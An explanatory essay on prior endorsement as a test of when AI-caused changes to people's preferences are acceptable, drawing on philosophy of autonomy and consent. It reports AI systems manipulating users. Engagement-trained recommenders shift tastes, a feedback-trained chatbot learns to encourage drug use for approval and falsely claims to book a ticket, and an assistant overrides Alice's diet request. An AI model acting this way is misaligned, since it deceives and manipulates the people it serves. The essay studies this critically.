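# Prior endorsement as a test for AI-induced preference change

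## How AI systems change what people want, and why a test is needed

AI-induced preference change is a change in what a person wants caused by their use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gives the example of YouTube recommendations turning a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend. Few people would object to that, but more might object if a chatbot became someone's main source of emotional support, or if a person lost interest in a goal that had mattered to them. AI developers therefore need a way to tell acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. One proposed test is prior endorsement, which is approval by the person as they were before the change.

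The problem has become more pressing as people take more private decisions to chatbots. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) examined 68,000 prompts from public records of chatbot use. They found that between 2023 and 2026 people increasingly treated the chatbot as an authority on subjective personal questions, such as whether to quit a job or whether a relationship was right for them. Another 140,000 prompts, donated by 52 volunteers, showed the same trend. Many people did not know they had this habit, and they disliked it when the researchers showed them.

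### Wanting and believing

A preference is a person's ranking or valuing of options. A belief is a view of how things are, including what an option will bring. Two people who agree that a new job pays better but is far from their friends can still disagree about whether to take it, because their preferences differ. Someone who stops ordering a dish after learning that it contains peanuts may have changed only their beliefs, since they already wanted to avoid an allergic reaction. A preference shift is a change over time in what a person wants or values, and behaviour alone often does not show whether one has happened.

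Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, make the same distinction in psychologists' terms, between cognitive states, which represent what the world is like, and conative states, which represent what it ought to be like. They class preferences as conative and define them broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that makes a person like or dislike something. This includes habits and emotional reactions as well as considered goals.

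Measuring preferences is harder than defining them. Economists often infer them from choices, but people sometimes choose badly. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that observation alone cannot establish both what a person prefers and how rational they are without added assumptions about what good choosing would look like. Asking people directly is also unreliable, since they may answer dishonestly and the wording of a question can sway them. Any AI system that serves people's preferences therefore serves a measurable proxy for them.

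### Scores in place of wants

A recommender system is software that selects what a user sees on a large platform. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives the examples of videos in a YouTube feed, products in an Amazon search, and posts in an Instagram timeline. The system displays a list of items, the user picks one, and the system chooses the next list based on the record of past lists and picks.

An AI system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. Developers rarely write the whole policy by hand. They write or learn a reward function, a numerical score for actions and outcomes that stands for what people want, and then train the system to find a policy that scores well. For recommender systems, the score usually measures engagement, meaning clicks, purchases or time spent. According to *Agentic AI*, YouTube moved from counting clicks to counting watch time and session length around 2011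 and 2012. Engagement data are plentiful and record what users do rather than what they say in a survey. But they don't show regret, so a person who watches videos until two in the morning while wishing they could stop looks satisfied in the data. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that behaviour is a poor guide to users' second-order desires, their desires about which desires to have.

To build a chatbot, developers first train a large language model, a program that produces text, on a large amount of writing. In the next stage, called training from human feedback, they pay annotators to compare or rate the model's answers, fit a reward function to those judgments, and adjust the model until its answers score higher. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes growing interest in also using thumbs-up and thumbs-down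 ratings from ordinary users. These ratings are free for the developer, and pleasing users helps its business.

### How changing the user can raise the score

An AI system scored on satisfaction or engagement can improve its score by changing people's preferences instead of satisfying the ones they already have.

AI systems can change people's preferences by changing their behaviour. People act on preferences they already hold, but Franklin and colleagues stress that behaviour often comes first and a new preference follows. In the psychological research that Kanwal and Tran review, people who have made a choice tend to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, most of all when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A recommender system that steers behaviour therefore also steers, to some degree, the preferences behind the user's later behaviour, and then uses that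 behaviour as new evidence of what the user wants.

Some preferences are also easier to satisfy than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest two reasons. A platform may hold far more content for one taste than for another, and a strong taste for one kind of content may produce more engagement than a lukewarm interest in several. In an invented example, a user with a mild interest in both cooking and football gives every clip a score of 5, while a devoted football fan gives every football clip a 9. Twenty tedious football clips, scoring 3 each, would turn the first user into a devoted fan. Those clips bring in 40 fewer points than the user's ordinary clips would have, but each football clip after that scores 4 points more, which makes up the difference within ten clips. Over a thousand clips, including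 the first twenty, the mild user yields 5,000 points and the converted one 8,880.

If policies that happen to turn users into football fans score higher, training moves towards them, even if nobody intends the conversion and the system has no concept of a football fan. The ordinary score does not penalise this. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well, provided the user remained engaged. In their simulations, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove different users' preferences towards the same point. However, the researchers wrote at the time that no one had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

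The experiments of Williams and colleagues show how readily chatbots learn such routes in training. They took a small language model that almost always behaved well and trained it in repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use or theft when this earned approval. Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such answers, it learned to identify those users from cues in their background, and it gave everyone else proper advice. The experiments are good evidence about what training can reward but weaker evidence about real users, and not all of them concern preferences. In one setting, the chatbot falsely reported that it had booked a ticket, which gives the user a false belief without changing what they want.

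### Influence without any incentive

Removing the incentive to influence people doesn't remove the influence, because any selection of content shows a person some things and leaves out others. In the football example, a score that looked only one clip ahead would never favour the twenty tedious clips. But when Carroll and colleagues simulated short-sighted recommenders of this kind, the recommenders still pushed users' preferences together, though less strongly than far-sighted ones.

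Chatbots can also change what people value without anyone trying to persuade them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), an experiment with 200 adults, chatbots instructed to recommend nothing still shifted people's value priorities for a short while. Even a developer with excellent intentions and a carefully chosen score will change some of the people who use the product, and will have to decide which changes are acceptable.

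### Alice and her assistant

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate that question with an example. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Should the assistant follow the earlier instruction or the later one?

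So far the assistant has not influenced anyone, and friends of people on diets regularly face the same difficulty. In the next version of the story, Alice's assistant was trained with rewards for her future satisfaction. During that training, soothing her worries about her health led to higher satisfaction than continually urging her to eat well. So the assistant soothes her, ignores her original request and supports her unhealthy routine. Alice ends up eating badly, but she feels no guilt and is truly satisfied.

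This example shows all three steps of the argument. Reassurance weakens Alice's concern for her health. Without that concern, she is easier to satisfy than when she has to resist fast food every evening. And training the AI system on satisfaction led it to reassure her.

Whether Alice thinks the assistant did well depends on when she is asked. Her later self (Alice after the preference shift) approves, but her earlier self would find the outcome horrifying and call the assistant manipulative. Carroll and colleagues ask which of her preferences should have authority, and build a formal model of reward functions that change. Judging the assistant by the satisfaction score favours the later self, though no one has argued for that choice.

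The story leaves open how the assistant soothed Alice. If it told her that fast food is harmless, it misled her about the facts, and one could condemn it for that alone. The case is harder if Alice knows exactly what the food is doing to her and no longer minds.

### Two rules that fail

Forbidding AI systems to influence preferences at all would rule out systems that are meant to influence them, such as the educational assistants and therapy chatbots that Carroll and colleagues name. A tutor has fallen short if its pupils never come to care about a good proof, and a therapy chatbot has not helped a despairing person if their outlook stays the same. Alice, too, wanted help changing how she ate. Most other systems could not obey the ban, because so much influence happens without any incentive for it. Kanwal and Tran call preventing all influence an implausible goal.

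A defender of the ban could make an exception for products whose declared purpose is to change people. This would allow tutors, but it would also allow a gambling app whose declared purpose is to make people love gambling, so someone would still have to answer the original question of which purposes are acceptable.

The opposite response is to allow any influence that the user ends up liking. This has some merit, because people are often grateful for changes they once resisted, and they judge them with experience of the result that they lacked beforehand. Kanwal and Tran give weight to whether a person's final preferences support the path that led to them, but they add other limits, including limits on manipulation.

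Taken alone, the rule favors manipulators, because successful manipulation leaves users satisfied. If an AI system can change what people like, it can also change whether they like what it did to them, so the more thorough its influence, the more easily that influence passes. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a gradual version of this, in which a system's own objectives become the user's wishes and the system then appears to serve them.

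Actual ratings give some support to the worry. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that users gave a thumbs-up more often to real chatbot conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them than to conversations in general. A thumbs-up is a quick reaction, and some of those users may have changed their minds later. People can also mistake the source of a judgment. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), professional analysts worked with AI agents that had been told to favour a randomly chosen option, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Yet Turner (2026) reports in *AI advice and expert judgment* that about half of those surveyed later rated the final recommendation as more their own than the AI's.

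### A candidate answer

In a 2022 article, Franklin and colleagues called for a new field, Preference Science, to deal with problems of this sort. They wanted psychologists, economists, computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers to work out together what preferences are and how AI systems change them. In their preliminary framework, preferences respond to a person's behaviour, their abilities, and the surroundings in which they choose. They proposed experiments that measure preference itself, whereas earlier work had mostly measured behaviour.

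With causal knowledge of that kind, a developer could predict what a system is likely to do to its users, but would still need a way to decide whether to go ahead. The authors recognised this, and distinguished preference change in general from permissible preference change and from outright manipulation. They held that any way of drawing the line must take into account people's preferences about their own preferences and about how those preferences change. They did not offer a finished rule, and left the new field to work out when changing someone's preferences is ethically appropriate.

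The prior endorsement test is a candidate for that rule. Under this test, a preference shift caused by an AI system is acceptable if the person, before the shift, approved of it or would have approved of it. A pupil who signs up with a tutor hoping to come to love mathematics has approved of the change in advance. Alice, who asked for help with her diet, would not have approved of losing the wish to keep to it.

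## What the prior endorsement test says, and its versions

The pupil and Alice are easy cases, because the pupil said yes and Alice had asked for the opposite of what she got. Most people who use an AI system have said nothing either way. To judge their cases, the test needs a more exact statement, which one can write as a sentence with blanks:

> A preference shift is acceptable if [who], as of [date], with [information], approved of [what] by [act].

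The word "if" is a sixth slot, in addition to the five in brackets, because people can mean three things by it. Approval may be necessary, so that no shift is acceptable without it. It may be sufficient, so that any shift with approval is acceptable, whatever else is true of the shift. Or it may be one reason among several, which other reasons can outweigh.

### A user who comes to prefer solitude

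In an invented example, Ruth is sociable and sees friends four evenings a week. Over a year, her AI assistant keeps suggesting quiet evenings, finds long novels for her, and sends polite excuses to people who invite her out. By December she would rather be alone, and she is content. Her preferences have changed, although she has learned nothing new about her friends or novels.

The story has three versions, which differ only in what was true in January. In the first, the assistant asked Ruth whether she would like help enjoying her own company more, and she agreed. In the second, it didn't ask, but she would have agreed, because she had long envied people who were happy on their own. In the third, it didn't ask either, and she would have refused, because she cared most about her friends.

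The first slot is for Ruth as she was in January. If Ruth as she is in December fills it, the test becomes one of later endorsement, and all three versions pass. The date matters because the change is gradual. By June Ruth has changed halfway, and if the assistant asks her only then, she may say yes even if she would have refused in January. The date therefore has to fall before the assistant's first suggestion.

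A strict version of the test requires that the person approve of both the result and the process that led to it. Ruth, for example, might welcome a fondness for solitude but still object to the excuses sent in her name.

Perhaps Ruth had heard only about "quieter evenings" when she agreed, and two old friendships then lapsed. Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that, contrary to a common view, this kind of ignorance does not make a decision less autonomous. But even if Taylor is right, Ruth could have made an autonomous decision to have quieter evenings without approving the loss of her friendships.

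The remaining slot is the act. Ruth may have expressly consented, failed to object, or done nothing, though she would have approved. As an example of failing to object, suppose the assistant described its plans in the eleventh paragraph of its settings page, which Ruth never opened unless the assistant asked her to. The table gives the verdicts for several combinations of act and force, with the other slots held fixed.

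| Version of the test | Ruth agreed | Ruth would have agreed | Ruth would have refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express consent, necessary and sufficient | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Express consent, sufficient only | Acceptable | Undecided | Undecided |
| Failure to object, sufficient | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Would have approved, necessary and sufficient | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
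| Would have approved, necessary only | Undecided | Undecided | Unacceptable |
| Would have approved, one reason among several | Counts in favour | Counts in favour | Counts against |

Failure to object is too weak a standard because it allows a change that Ruth would have refused. Requiring her express consent may be too strict, since that rules out a change she would have been glad to be offered.

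AI researchers Ashton and Franklin (2022) propose something close to express consent in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. They suggest that if a recommender system could foresee how an item would change a user, it could ask whether the user was comfortable with that change before showing the item. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content in advance. Some users like the shifts a recommender causes, they argue, and tracing causes cannot separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones. A developer therefore has to learn the user's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences.

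Both strong readings of "if" have counterexamples. Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* describes a teenager, Ann, who longs to be a pop star, has a terrible voice, and wants nobody to interfere with her dream. Zinke thinks her parents should still try to interest her in painting, sport or perhaps punk. If Zinke is right, prior endorsement is not always necessary, although the example would be less convincing if Ann were an adult.

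*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) gives an example that counts against the sufficient reading. A boxer who steps into the ring has consented to the punches. This will not change the mind of someone who thinks boxing is wrong, but they will probably think the punch less wrong than the same punch thrown at a stranger. Consent can therefore matter by degrees, and Enoch accepts that hypothetical consent (consent that a person would have given) might matter without being necessary or sufficient for anything. The easiest reading to defend treats approval as one reason among several, but a developer who adopts it can no longer decide from the test alone whether a preference change is acceptable.

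### The case for the test

The argument for giving prior endorsement any weight is that people have authority over their own lives, that this authority covers what they become, and that the earlier self is the only self the change has not produced.

Wilkinson (2023), in *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism*, quotes John Stuart Mill for the claim about authority: "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." Enoch (2022), in *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, starts from the milder assumption that, other things being equal, a life is better when the person's own values and choices shape it.

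Preference utilitarians hold that right actions are those that satisfy the most preferences, so their theory doesn't require any of this. Zinke points out that the theory is neutral between changing the world to fit a preference and changing the preference to fit the world. She imagines a preference adjustment machine that deletes every unsatisfied preference of the person plugged into it and makes them want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. If only satisfaction matters, everyone ought to plug in, which Zinke finds hard to accept. She concludes that preference utilitarians need a principle for when to change the world and when to change the preference, and that the reasons for such a principle seem to come from autonomy, which has no natural place in their theory. They can still avoid giving people a say in how their preferences change by agreeing that everyone ought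 to plug in, but that is a lot to accept.

This authority seems to extend to what a person becomes. People emigrate or have children knowing that they may come to want different things, and the decision is still theirs. Derek Parfit's work on personal identity, which Wilkinson draws on, gives a reason for caution. According to Parfit, what matters in a person's survival is physical and psychological connections, such as memories and character traits, which come in degrees. Where they are weak, the later self is in the relevant respects like someone else. Parfit argued that future selves, like future generations, "have no vote", so people ought not to do to them what it would be wrong to do to others. He concluded that autonomy includes no right to impose great harm on oneself for no good reason.

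Wilkinson gives the example of John, who in his twenties became infatuated with a novel about a man who makes his decisions by rolling dice. John rolled dice to decide whether doctors should resuscitate him if his heart ever stopped. The roll came out against it, and he registered a document refusing resuscitation. He soon gave up the dice but forgot about the document. At 50, in good health, he collapses at a party. It is hard to believe that a dice roll from his twenties should determine whether doctors resuscitate him.

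This objection is much weaker in Ruth's case. Only a year separates January from December, most of her memory and character is intact, and nobody has clearly harmed her. But the objection gets stronger as the change gets bigger, so the earlier self has the least authority over the changes that people might most want to control in advance.

The earlier self's approval is worth more than that of December's Ruth because the change did not produce the earlier self. But an AI system could have influenced her before this change began. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might first shift a user's meta-preferences and then change her other preferences with her approval, though they leave open how easy this would be. Zinke makes the point more generally. If someone prefers that nobody interfere with her preferences, an interferer can change that preference first, so that later interference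 no longer goes against it.

The argument needs the earlier date, because Ruth then gives her approval before the assistant has influenced her wishes. But that independence does not make her a good judge of a life she has never tried.

### What hypothetical consent can justify

AI systems seldom ask before they change someone, so much depends on whether the person would have agreed if asked. Hypothetical consent is familiar from medicine, where a doctor gives an unconscious patient a blood transfusion because the patient would have consented if awake. Enoch thinks this reasoning can be sound, but only once two objections are answered.

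One objection to relying on hypothetical consent is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it. On this view, Ruth's hypothetical yes does not give permission. The other objection is that her hypothetical yes adds nothing to the justification. Ruth would have agreed for reasons, such as her envy of people who are happy alone. If those reasons justify the change, they do so without her imagined answer.

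Enoch answers the objection that hypothetical consent is idle with a comparison from chemistry. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. When any of them would have had the same biological effect, solubility explains the effect better than the particular structure does. Similarly, the unconscious patient might have consented from fear of death, from duty to her family or from a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible whichever reason she had, her hypothetical consent helps explain why it is permissible, even though the consent rests on further reasons.

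Enoch answers the comparison with water by looking at why actual consent matters. Two unconscious patients would both have refused a transfusion, one because she is a committed Christian Scientist and the other because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks that the doctor may treat the man, and that treating the woman is at least more troubling. Her refusal is part of who she is, and she wants to keep the commitment behind it, whereas he might gladly be rid of his fear. Enoch uses the term "nonalienation" for the concern that a person's life should follow the commitments they identify with.

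The other concern is sovereignty, or who gets to decide. Enoch imagines insisting on the salt at dinner while his daughter withholds it for the sake of his health. None of his deep commitments are in danger, but the decision is his, and it doesn't matter what he would have decided in other conditions. Hypothetical consent therefore cannot satisfy the concern for sovereignty, though it can sometimes satisfy the concern for nonalienation. Schwan, writing about patients' capacity to make decisions, separates the same two concerns and calls them authenticity and sovereignty.

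Ruth is awake, and the assistant could have asked her at any time. Whether to become a solitary person is surely at least as much her decision as how much salt to put on her dinner. The fact that she would have agreed is some evidence that the change did not go against who she was, but it does not entitle the assistant to make the change without asking. She may also mind not having been asked. Enoch mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking.

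A hypothetical refusal matters more. In the version where Ruth cared most about her friends, she resembles the Christian Scientist, and the assistant wore away something central to her. If she would have refused only because of a dread of silence that she wanted to be rid of, she would be closer to the man who fears needles, and the main complaint would be that the assistant decided for her.

Broström and Johansson (2007), writing a decade before Enoch in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, were more sceptical. They discuss relatives and doctors who try to decide as an incompetent patient would have decided. People have good reasons to let others make their own choices: choosing can be pleasant, it teaches independence, people tend to know their own interests, and they take responsibility for what they choose. Broström and Johansson argue that none of these reasons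 simply carries over to a choice that nobody made. Choosing for oneself may also be good in itself, but if that value carried over, deciding for a competent adult as she would have decided should be almost as good as letting her decide, and it looks paternalistic instead.

Broström and Johansson disagree with Enoch less than it seems. They set aside the idea of autonomy as fidelity to a person's deepest values, which is close to what Enoch calls nonalienation. But the two accounts largely agree about a competent person who could answer for herself.

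Their complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. "What she would have decided" has no definite answer until someone specifies the circumstances. Ruth might have said yes on the morning after a dull party and no on the way to a good one. If the assistant's developer picks the circumstances, it can probably find some in which she agrees. Even a definite answer may mislead. *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (2025), an editorial in the American Journal of Bioethics, discusses Brudney's argument that asking what a patient would choose may fail to give the morally correct answer in many common situations.

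### Approval by an ideal self

Some philosophers would require the approval of an improved Ruth instead of the actual one, which is a different test from prior endorsement. Zinke cites Richard Arneson's account of ideal preferences, which are those a person would have after deliberating thoroughly, calmly and clear-headedly, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning.

Ruth's thoughts in January about living alone show the difference. She thinks that if she lived alone, she would want her sister to drag her out every Friday. If she actually lived alone, she might want her sister to stay away. She also thinks she would have supper with her aunt next door, because she has forgotten that her aunt has moved.

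The plan about the aunt rests on a mistake, so one can discount it. The wish about Fridays is a real preference that Ruth has now, although she may resent it later if it still binds her. She does not have the wish to be left in peace, and may never have it. That wish would also depend on how she came to live alone, since a bereavement, a quarrel or an AI assistant might each leave her wanting something different. An assistant that served that wish could therefore help to choose what she ends up wanting, by choosing how she comes to live alone.

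Under the prior endorsement test, the wish about Fridays counts, and someone may first tell Ruth that her aunt has moved. Idealization starts with the same harmless correction but goes much further. A fully informed Ruth would also know what it is like to be content alone, and her judgement might then match that of the solitary woman the assistant is about to turn her into.

Enoch argues that in such cases an ideal response can legitimately replace an actual one only if the replacement fits our reason for caring about the response. If we care because Ruth has authority over her own life, an ideal Ruth cannot overrule the actual one. Suppose Ruth would have refused the change because she wrongly believed her friends would never forgive her. An ideal Ruth would know better and might agree, so the change could pass the ideal test but fail prior endorsement.

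In another of Enoch's examples, someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and a bystander who doesn't speak their language holds them back until an interpreter can arrive. The bystander has to guess what the walker would want if they knew about the bridge. Ruth's assistant speaks her language, so it can tell her in January that her friends would forgive her, and then ask her what she wants.

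## Preferences about one's own future preferences

When Ruth's assistant asks her in January whether she would like to enjoy solitude more, it is asking what she wants to want. The best-known account of such attitudes is Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a drink. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire.

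Frankfurt compares two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to stay clean. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, does not care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt holds that a wanton is not a person in the full sense, even if he reasons well about how to get the drug.

People can also want a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug, to understand the patients better, but doesn't want to take it. He called the stronger attitude of wanting a desire to be the one that moves you to act a "second-order volition". Ruth might like to feel the appeal of a quiet evening and still intend to keep seeing her friends. Her approval of the feeling would not cover a change that kept her at home.

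### Three preferences about preferences

Frankfurt's addict has an attitude to the desires he has now, but the prior endorsement test concerns what a person will want later. Ashton and Franklin therefore distinguish attitudes to present preferences from attitudes to future preferences, and distinguish both from attitudes to the causes of preference change.

They sort present preferences into four combinations, according to whether a person likes or dislikes something and whether the person likes or dislikes that fact about themselves. The film and exercise examples in this table are theirs, and the other two are invented.

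| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| Likes having this preference | Righteous pleasure: enjoying vegetables and being glad of it | Righteous hatred: detesting gossip and being glad of it |
| Dislikes having this preference | Guilty pleasure: enjoying a film and wishing one didn't | Guilty hatred: disliking exercise and regretting it |

They call a preference about one's future preferences a "conative preference", using the word more narrowly than psychologists do. One of them, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. Preference-change preferences are about what causes one's preferences to change. People generally welcome self-development, in which they change through knowledge or experience they have sought out, and object to manipulation.

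A person's attitude toward a preference they have now can differ from their attitude toward having it in the future. Suppose a man isn't ashamed of disliking mushrooms but would like to enjoy them next year. He would happily learn to like them by trying recipes, but would object if a shopping app changed his taste by hiding every other vegetable. Another man is embarrassed by his love of sentimental ballads but would be sorry to lose it. Ashton and Franklin likewise note that someone with a guilty pleasure may not want to give it up.

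The test relies on preferences about future preferences, because approving of a preference shift means having such a preference. The strict version, which also requires approval of the process, relies on preferences about what causes the shift as well. Guilt about a present preference is only a clue that someone wants to change it, and an AI system that treated embarrassment as a request for change would steer the second man away from ballads against his wishes. Ignoring people's wishes about the future can also harm them. A recommender that learns that the author never buys mushrooms will stop suggesting them, and Ashton and Franklin warn that systems can in this way trap people in preferences they would like to leave behind.

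### Watson's objection

Gary Watson argued in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire has no special authority just because it is about another desire. Frankfurt's unwilling addict has a craving and also wants that craving to lose, but Watson saw the second desire as just one more competing desire. Adding a third attitude, such as being glad to have the second desire, doesn't solve the problem, because the third would need a fourth to support it, and so on without end.

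This regress can matter in practice. In an invented example, Nora is a barrister who wishes she cared less about her career. Her father told her throughout her childhood that ambition was unattractive in a woman. She suspects the wish comes from him, and she would rather not have it. If her AI assistant offers to make her less ambitious and she accepts, she is acting on a second-order desire that she rejects.

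Frankfurt replied that the series stops when a person identifies with one of her desires. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), he explained why stopping there need not be arbitrary. Someone who checks a sum may reasonably stop after the second check if she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. Similarly, a person can stop questioning a desire once she has no unresolved doubts about it. Nora has unresolved doubts, so her yes is a weak endorsement.

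Watson's own answer was that people usually ask which course of action is worth taking, and seldom which of their desires they want to win. Their answers form a fairly settled system of values, which differs in kind from their urges. A mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath does not, even for a moment, value doing so. On this view, Nora should ask whether a less ambitious life would be a better one, and her approval counts if it expresses her answer. This avoids the regress, but Nora could have got her values, too, from her father, and Watson later conceded that people sometimes wholeheartedly pursue things they do not judge best.

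Both replies give a reason to trust an endorsement more when the person has no doubts about it, or when it fits what she has long thought worthwhile. Neither shows that a higher-order preference should take priority simply because it is higher-order. Franklin and colleagues likewise write that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If Ruth has vaguely wished for years that she were more self-sufficient, but loves her evenings out, the vague wish is a poor reason to take them away. The case for the test survives Watson's objection because it rests on Ruth's authority over her own life and on the fact that the change had not yet influenced her, rather than on the rank of her desires.

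### Whether meta-preferences are more stable

Ashton and Franklin claim that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. If true, this would help the test, because Ruth's answer would depend less on the day the assistant asked. Their example is a fast-food restaurant, which may change what a person wants to eat right now but not their wish to be healthy. They acknowledge that a larger event, such as a chronic illness, can change that wish too.

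In support, they cite only Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a work of philosophy, and they report no measurements. Their example also compares a craving that lasts an hour with an aim that lasts for years. But many ordinary preferences are durable, such as supporting the same football club for sixty years, and many meta-preferences fade quickly, such as a resolution to become a person who loves running that has to be made again every January.

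A fair test of the claim would follow the same people for months and record both what they liked and what they wished they liked. There is already some reason to doubt it. According to Franklin and colleagues, people often resolve conflicts between their preferences inconsistently, depending on their circumstances, their company and how someone presents the issue. Rahman and colleagues also observed brief shifts in value priorities, which are at least closely related to meta-preferences. The claim is plausible for broad aims such as health, but a developer should not assume it for everything a user says about who they want to be.

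### People with no view, and people with two

Perhaps everyone has some preferences about their own future preferences, but nobody has them about most of the changes an AI system could cause. Few people, for example, have considered whether they would like to be fonder of oat milk, so if a recommender makes them fonder of it, they have neither approved nor refused the change. A test that requires actual approval would forbid this change, along with most of what recommenders do. A test based on what people would have said if asked has a different problem, because asking them might create the opinion it was meant to discover. Both problems strengthen the case for treating approval as one reason among several, since the developer can then decide on other grounds, such as whether the change does any harm.

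Someone who has thought about a change to her preferences and doesn't mind it has given something close to permission. That isn't true of someone who has no view because she has never thought about the change, and she might mind a great deal if she did. She may also have no opinion about oat milk but firmly object to anyone steering her tastes in secret.

Some people have conflicting preferences about their future preferences. Suppose Ruth would like to be more self-sufficient, but would also like to remain someone her friends can call at any hour. A growing taste for solitude would serve the first wish and frustrate the second. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people also want their ethical views to be consistent, which is a third-order preference, but wanting consistency does not settle which wish should give way. If one wish is much stronger, that may settle it. If neither is, then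 on Frankfurt's later account Ruth is not wholehearted about either, and it is hard to say that she approves of the change. The assistant should then treat her as not having approved, because otherwise a developer could justify almost any change to an ambivalent person by citing whichever of her wishes favoured it.

### Preferences that are convenient to hold

Some people may approve of a change because the new preferences would be more pleasant to live with. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea in an economic model where people adopt worldviews, which determine how they judge their experiences. A person considering a new worldview judges the life it would lead to partly by her current worldview and partly by the new one. A trait called "mindset flexibility" determines how much weight each gets.

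If w is the weight on the present outlook, from 0 to 1, the value of changing is

> (1 − w) × score of the new life under the new outlook + w × score of the new life under the present outlook

Suppose that Ruth could have any of three outlooks, with these invented scores.

| Outlook | Evening with friends | Evening alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 6 | 2 |
| In between | 7 | 6 |
| Solitary | 2 | 12 |

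Ruth is sociable in January, so she sees her friends and scores 6. If she became solitary, she would stay at home, which scores 12 under the new outlook and 2 under her present one. She welcomes the change if its weighted average score is above 6, where w is the weight on her present outlook. If she is flexible, with w at one quarter, the change scores 9.5 and she welcomes it, but if she is less flexible, with w at three quarters, it scores 4.5 and she refuses.

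The less flexible Ruth can still become solitary if she changes in two steps and does not foresee the second. With the in-between outlook, she would keep seeing her friends and enjoy it slightly more, so she values that change at 6.25, compared with 6 for staying as she is. After that change, she values becoming solitary at 7.5, compared with 7 for keeping the in-between outlook. She approves of each step when she takes it, although in January she would have refused the two together. The test therefore has to include her January judgment of where the steps lead, as well as of the first step.

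In the mathematical appendix to their article, Bernheim and colleagues prove that a suitable intermediate worldview can gradually lead people to a distant one, even if they foresee the entire path. They also prove that someone who considers the distant worldview bad enough will hold on to part of her old one for a long time to avoid ending up there.

The flexible Ruth is the harder case for prior endorsement. She approves of becoming solitary because solitary people are easier to satisfy on these scores. An assistant optimizing for high ratings with little effort could openly offer her the change, and she would accept. Zinke's preference adjustment machine would appeal to her for the same reason. The test was meant to stop AI systems from raising their scores by making people easy to please, but it allows this when people want to be easy to please.

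This result seems right if she understands what she is giving up, since it is her life and she has chosen contentment. But a developer cannot assume that its users are like her, because the less flexible Ruth refuses the same offer. The model also requires a common scale on which 12 under one outlook is twice 6 under another, and it is doubtful that anyone could construct one. People also want to change for reasons other than convenience. For example, many people who try to consume more sustainably do not expect to enjoy it.

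### Inferring meta-preferences from choices

To apply the test, a developer has to learn people's meta-preferences. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* argues that economists could use data on second-order preferences to learn what people identify with and who they wish to become. *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change* (Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze, 2020) instead works out what an observer could infer from choices alone.

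They describe each option as a bundle of attributes. At any time, only some attributes are relevant to a person's choices. When she becomes aware of an attribute, she can make it relevant or irrelevant from then on, and this is the only way her preferences change. Her meta-preference ranks the possible sets of relevant attributes. Between one period and the next, she moves to the highest-ranked set she can reach, given the attributes she has become aware of.

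Their main example is an employer who, in her first year, always picks a man over an otherwise identical woman, which shows that gender is relevant to her choices. In her second year she is indifferent between such candidates, so the observer infers that she prefers ignoring gender to taking it into account. If she favours men again in the third year, no fixed meta-preference can explain the sequence unless another attribute has become relevant in the meantime.

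Boissonnet and colleagues prove that a meta-preference of this kind can explain a series of choices exactly when two conditions hold. Changes in the relevant attributes must account for every change in preference, and the person must not reverse a decision about an attribute unless her attitude to some other attribute has changed too. They give nudges and conformism as standard examples of non-deliberate changes, which may violate the second condition. A violation may also mean that the observer has listed the wrong attributes.

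Even when both conditions hold, we can infer little about the person's motive from the inferred ranking. Boissonnet and colleagues stress that she merely behaves as if she had that ranking. Someone who wants to live sustainably and learns how meat production harms the environment may start to count this against meat because she wants to be consistent, or she may decide to ignore it because she likes meat. The model can represent either response as following a meta-preference.

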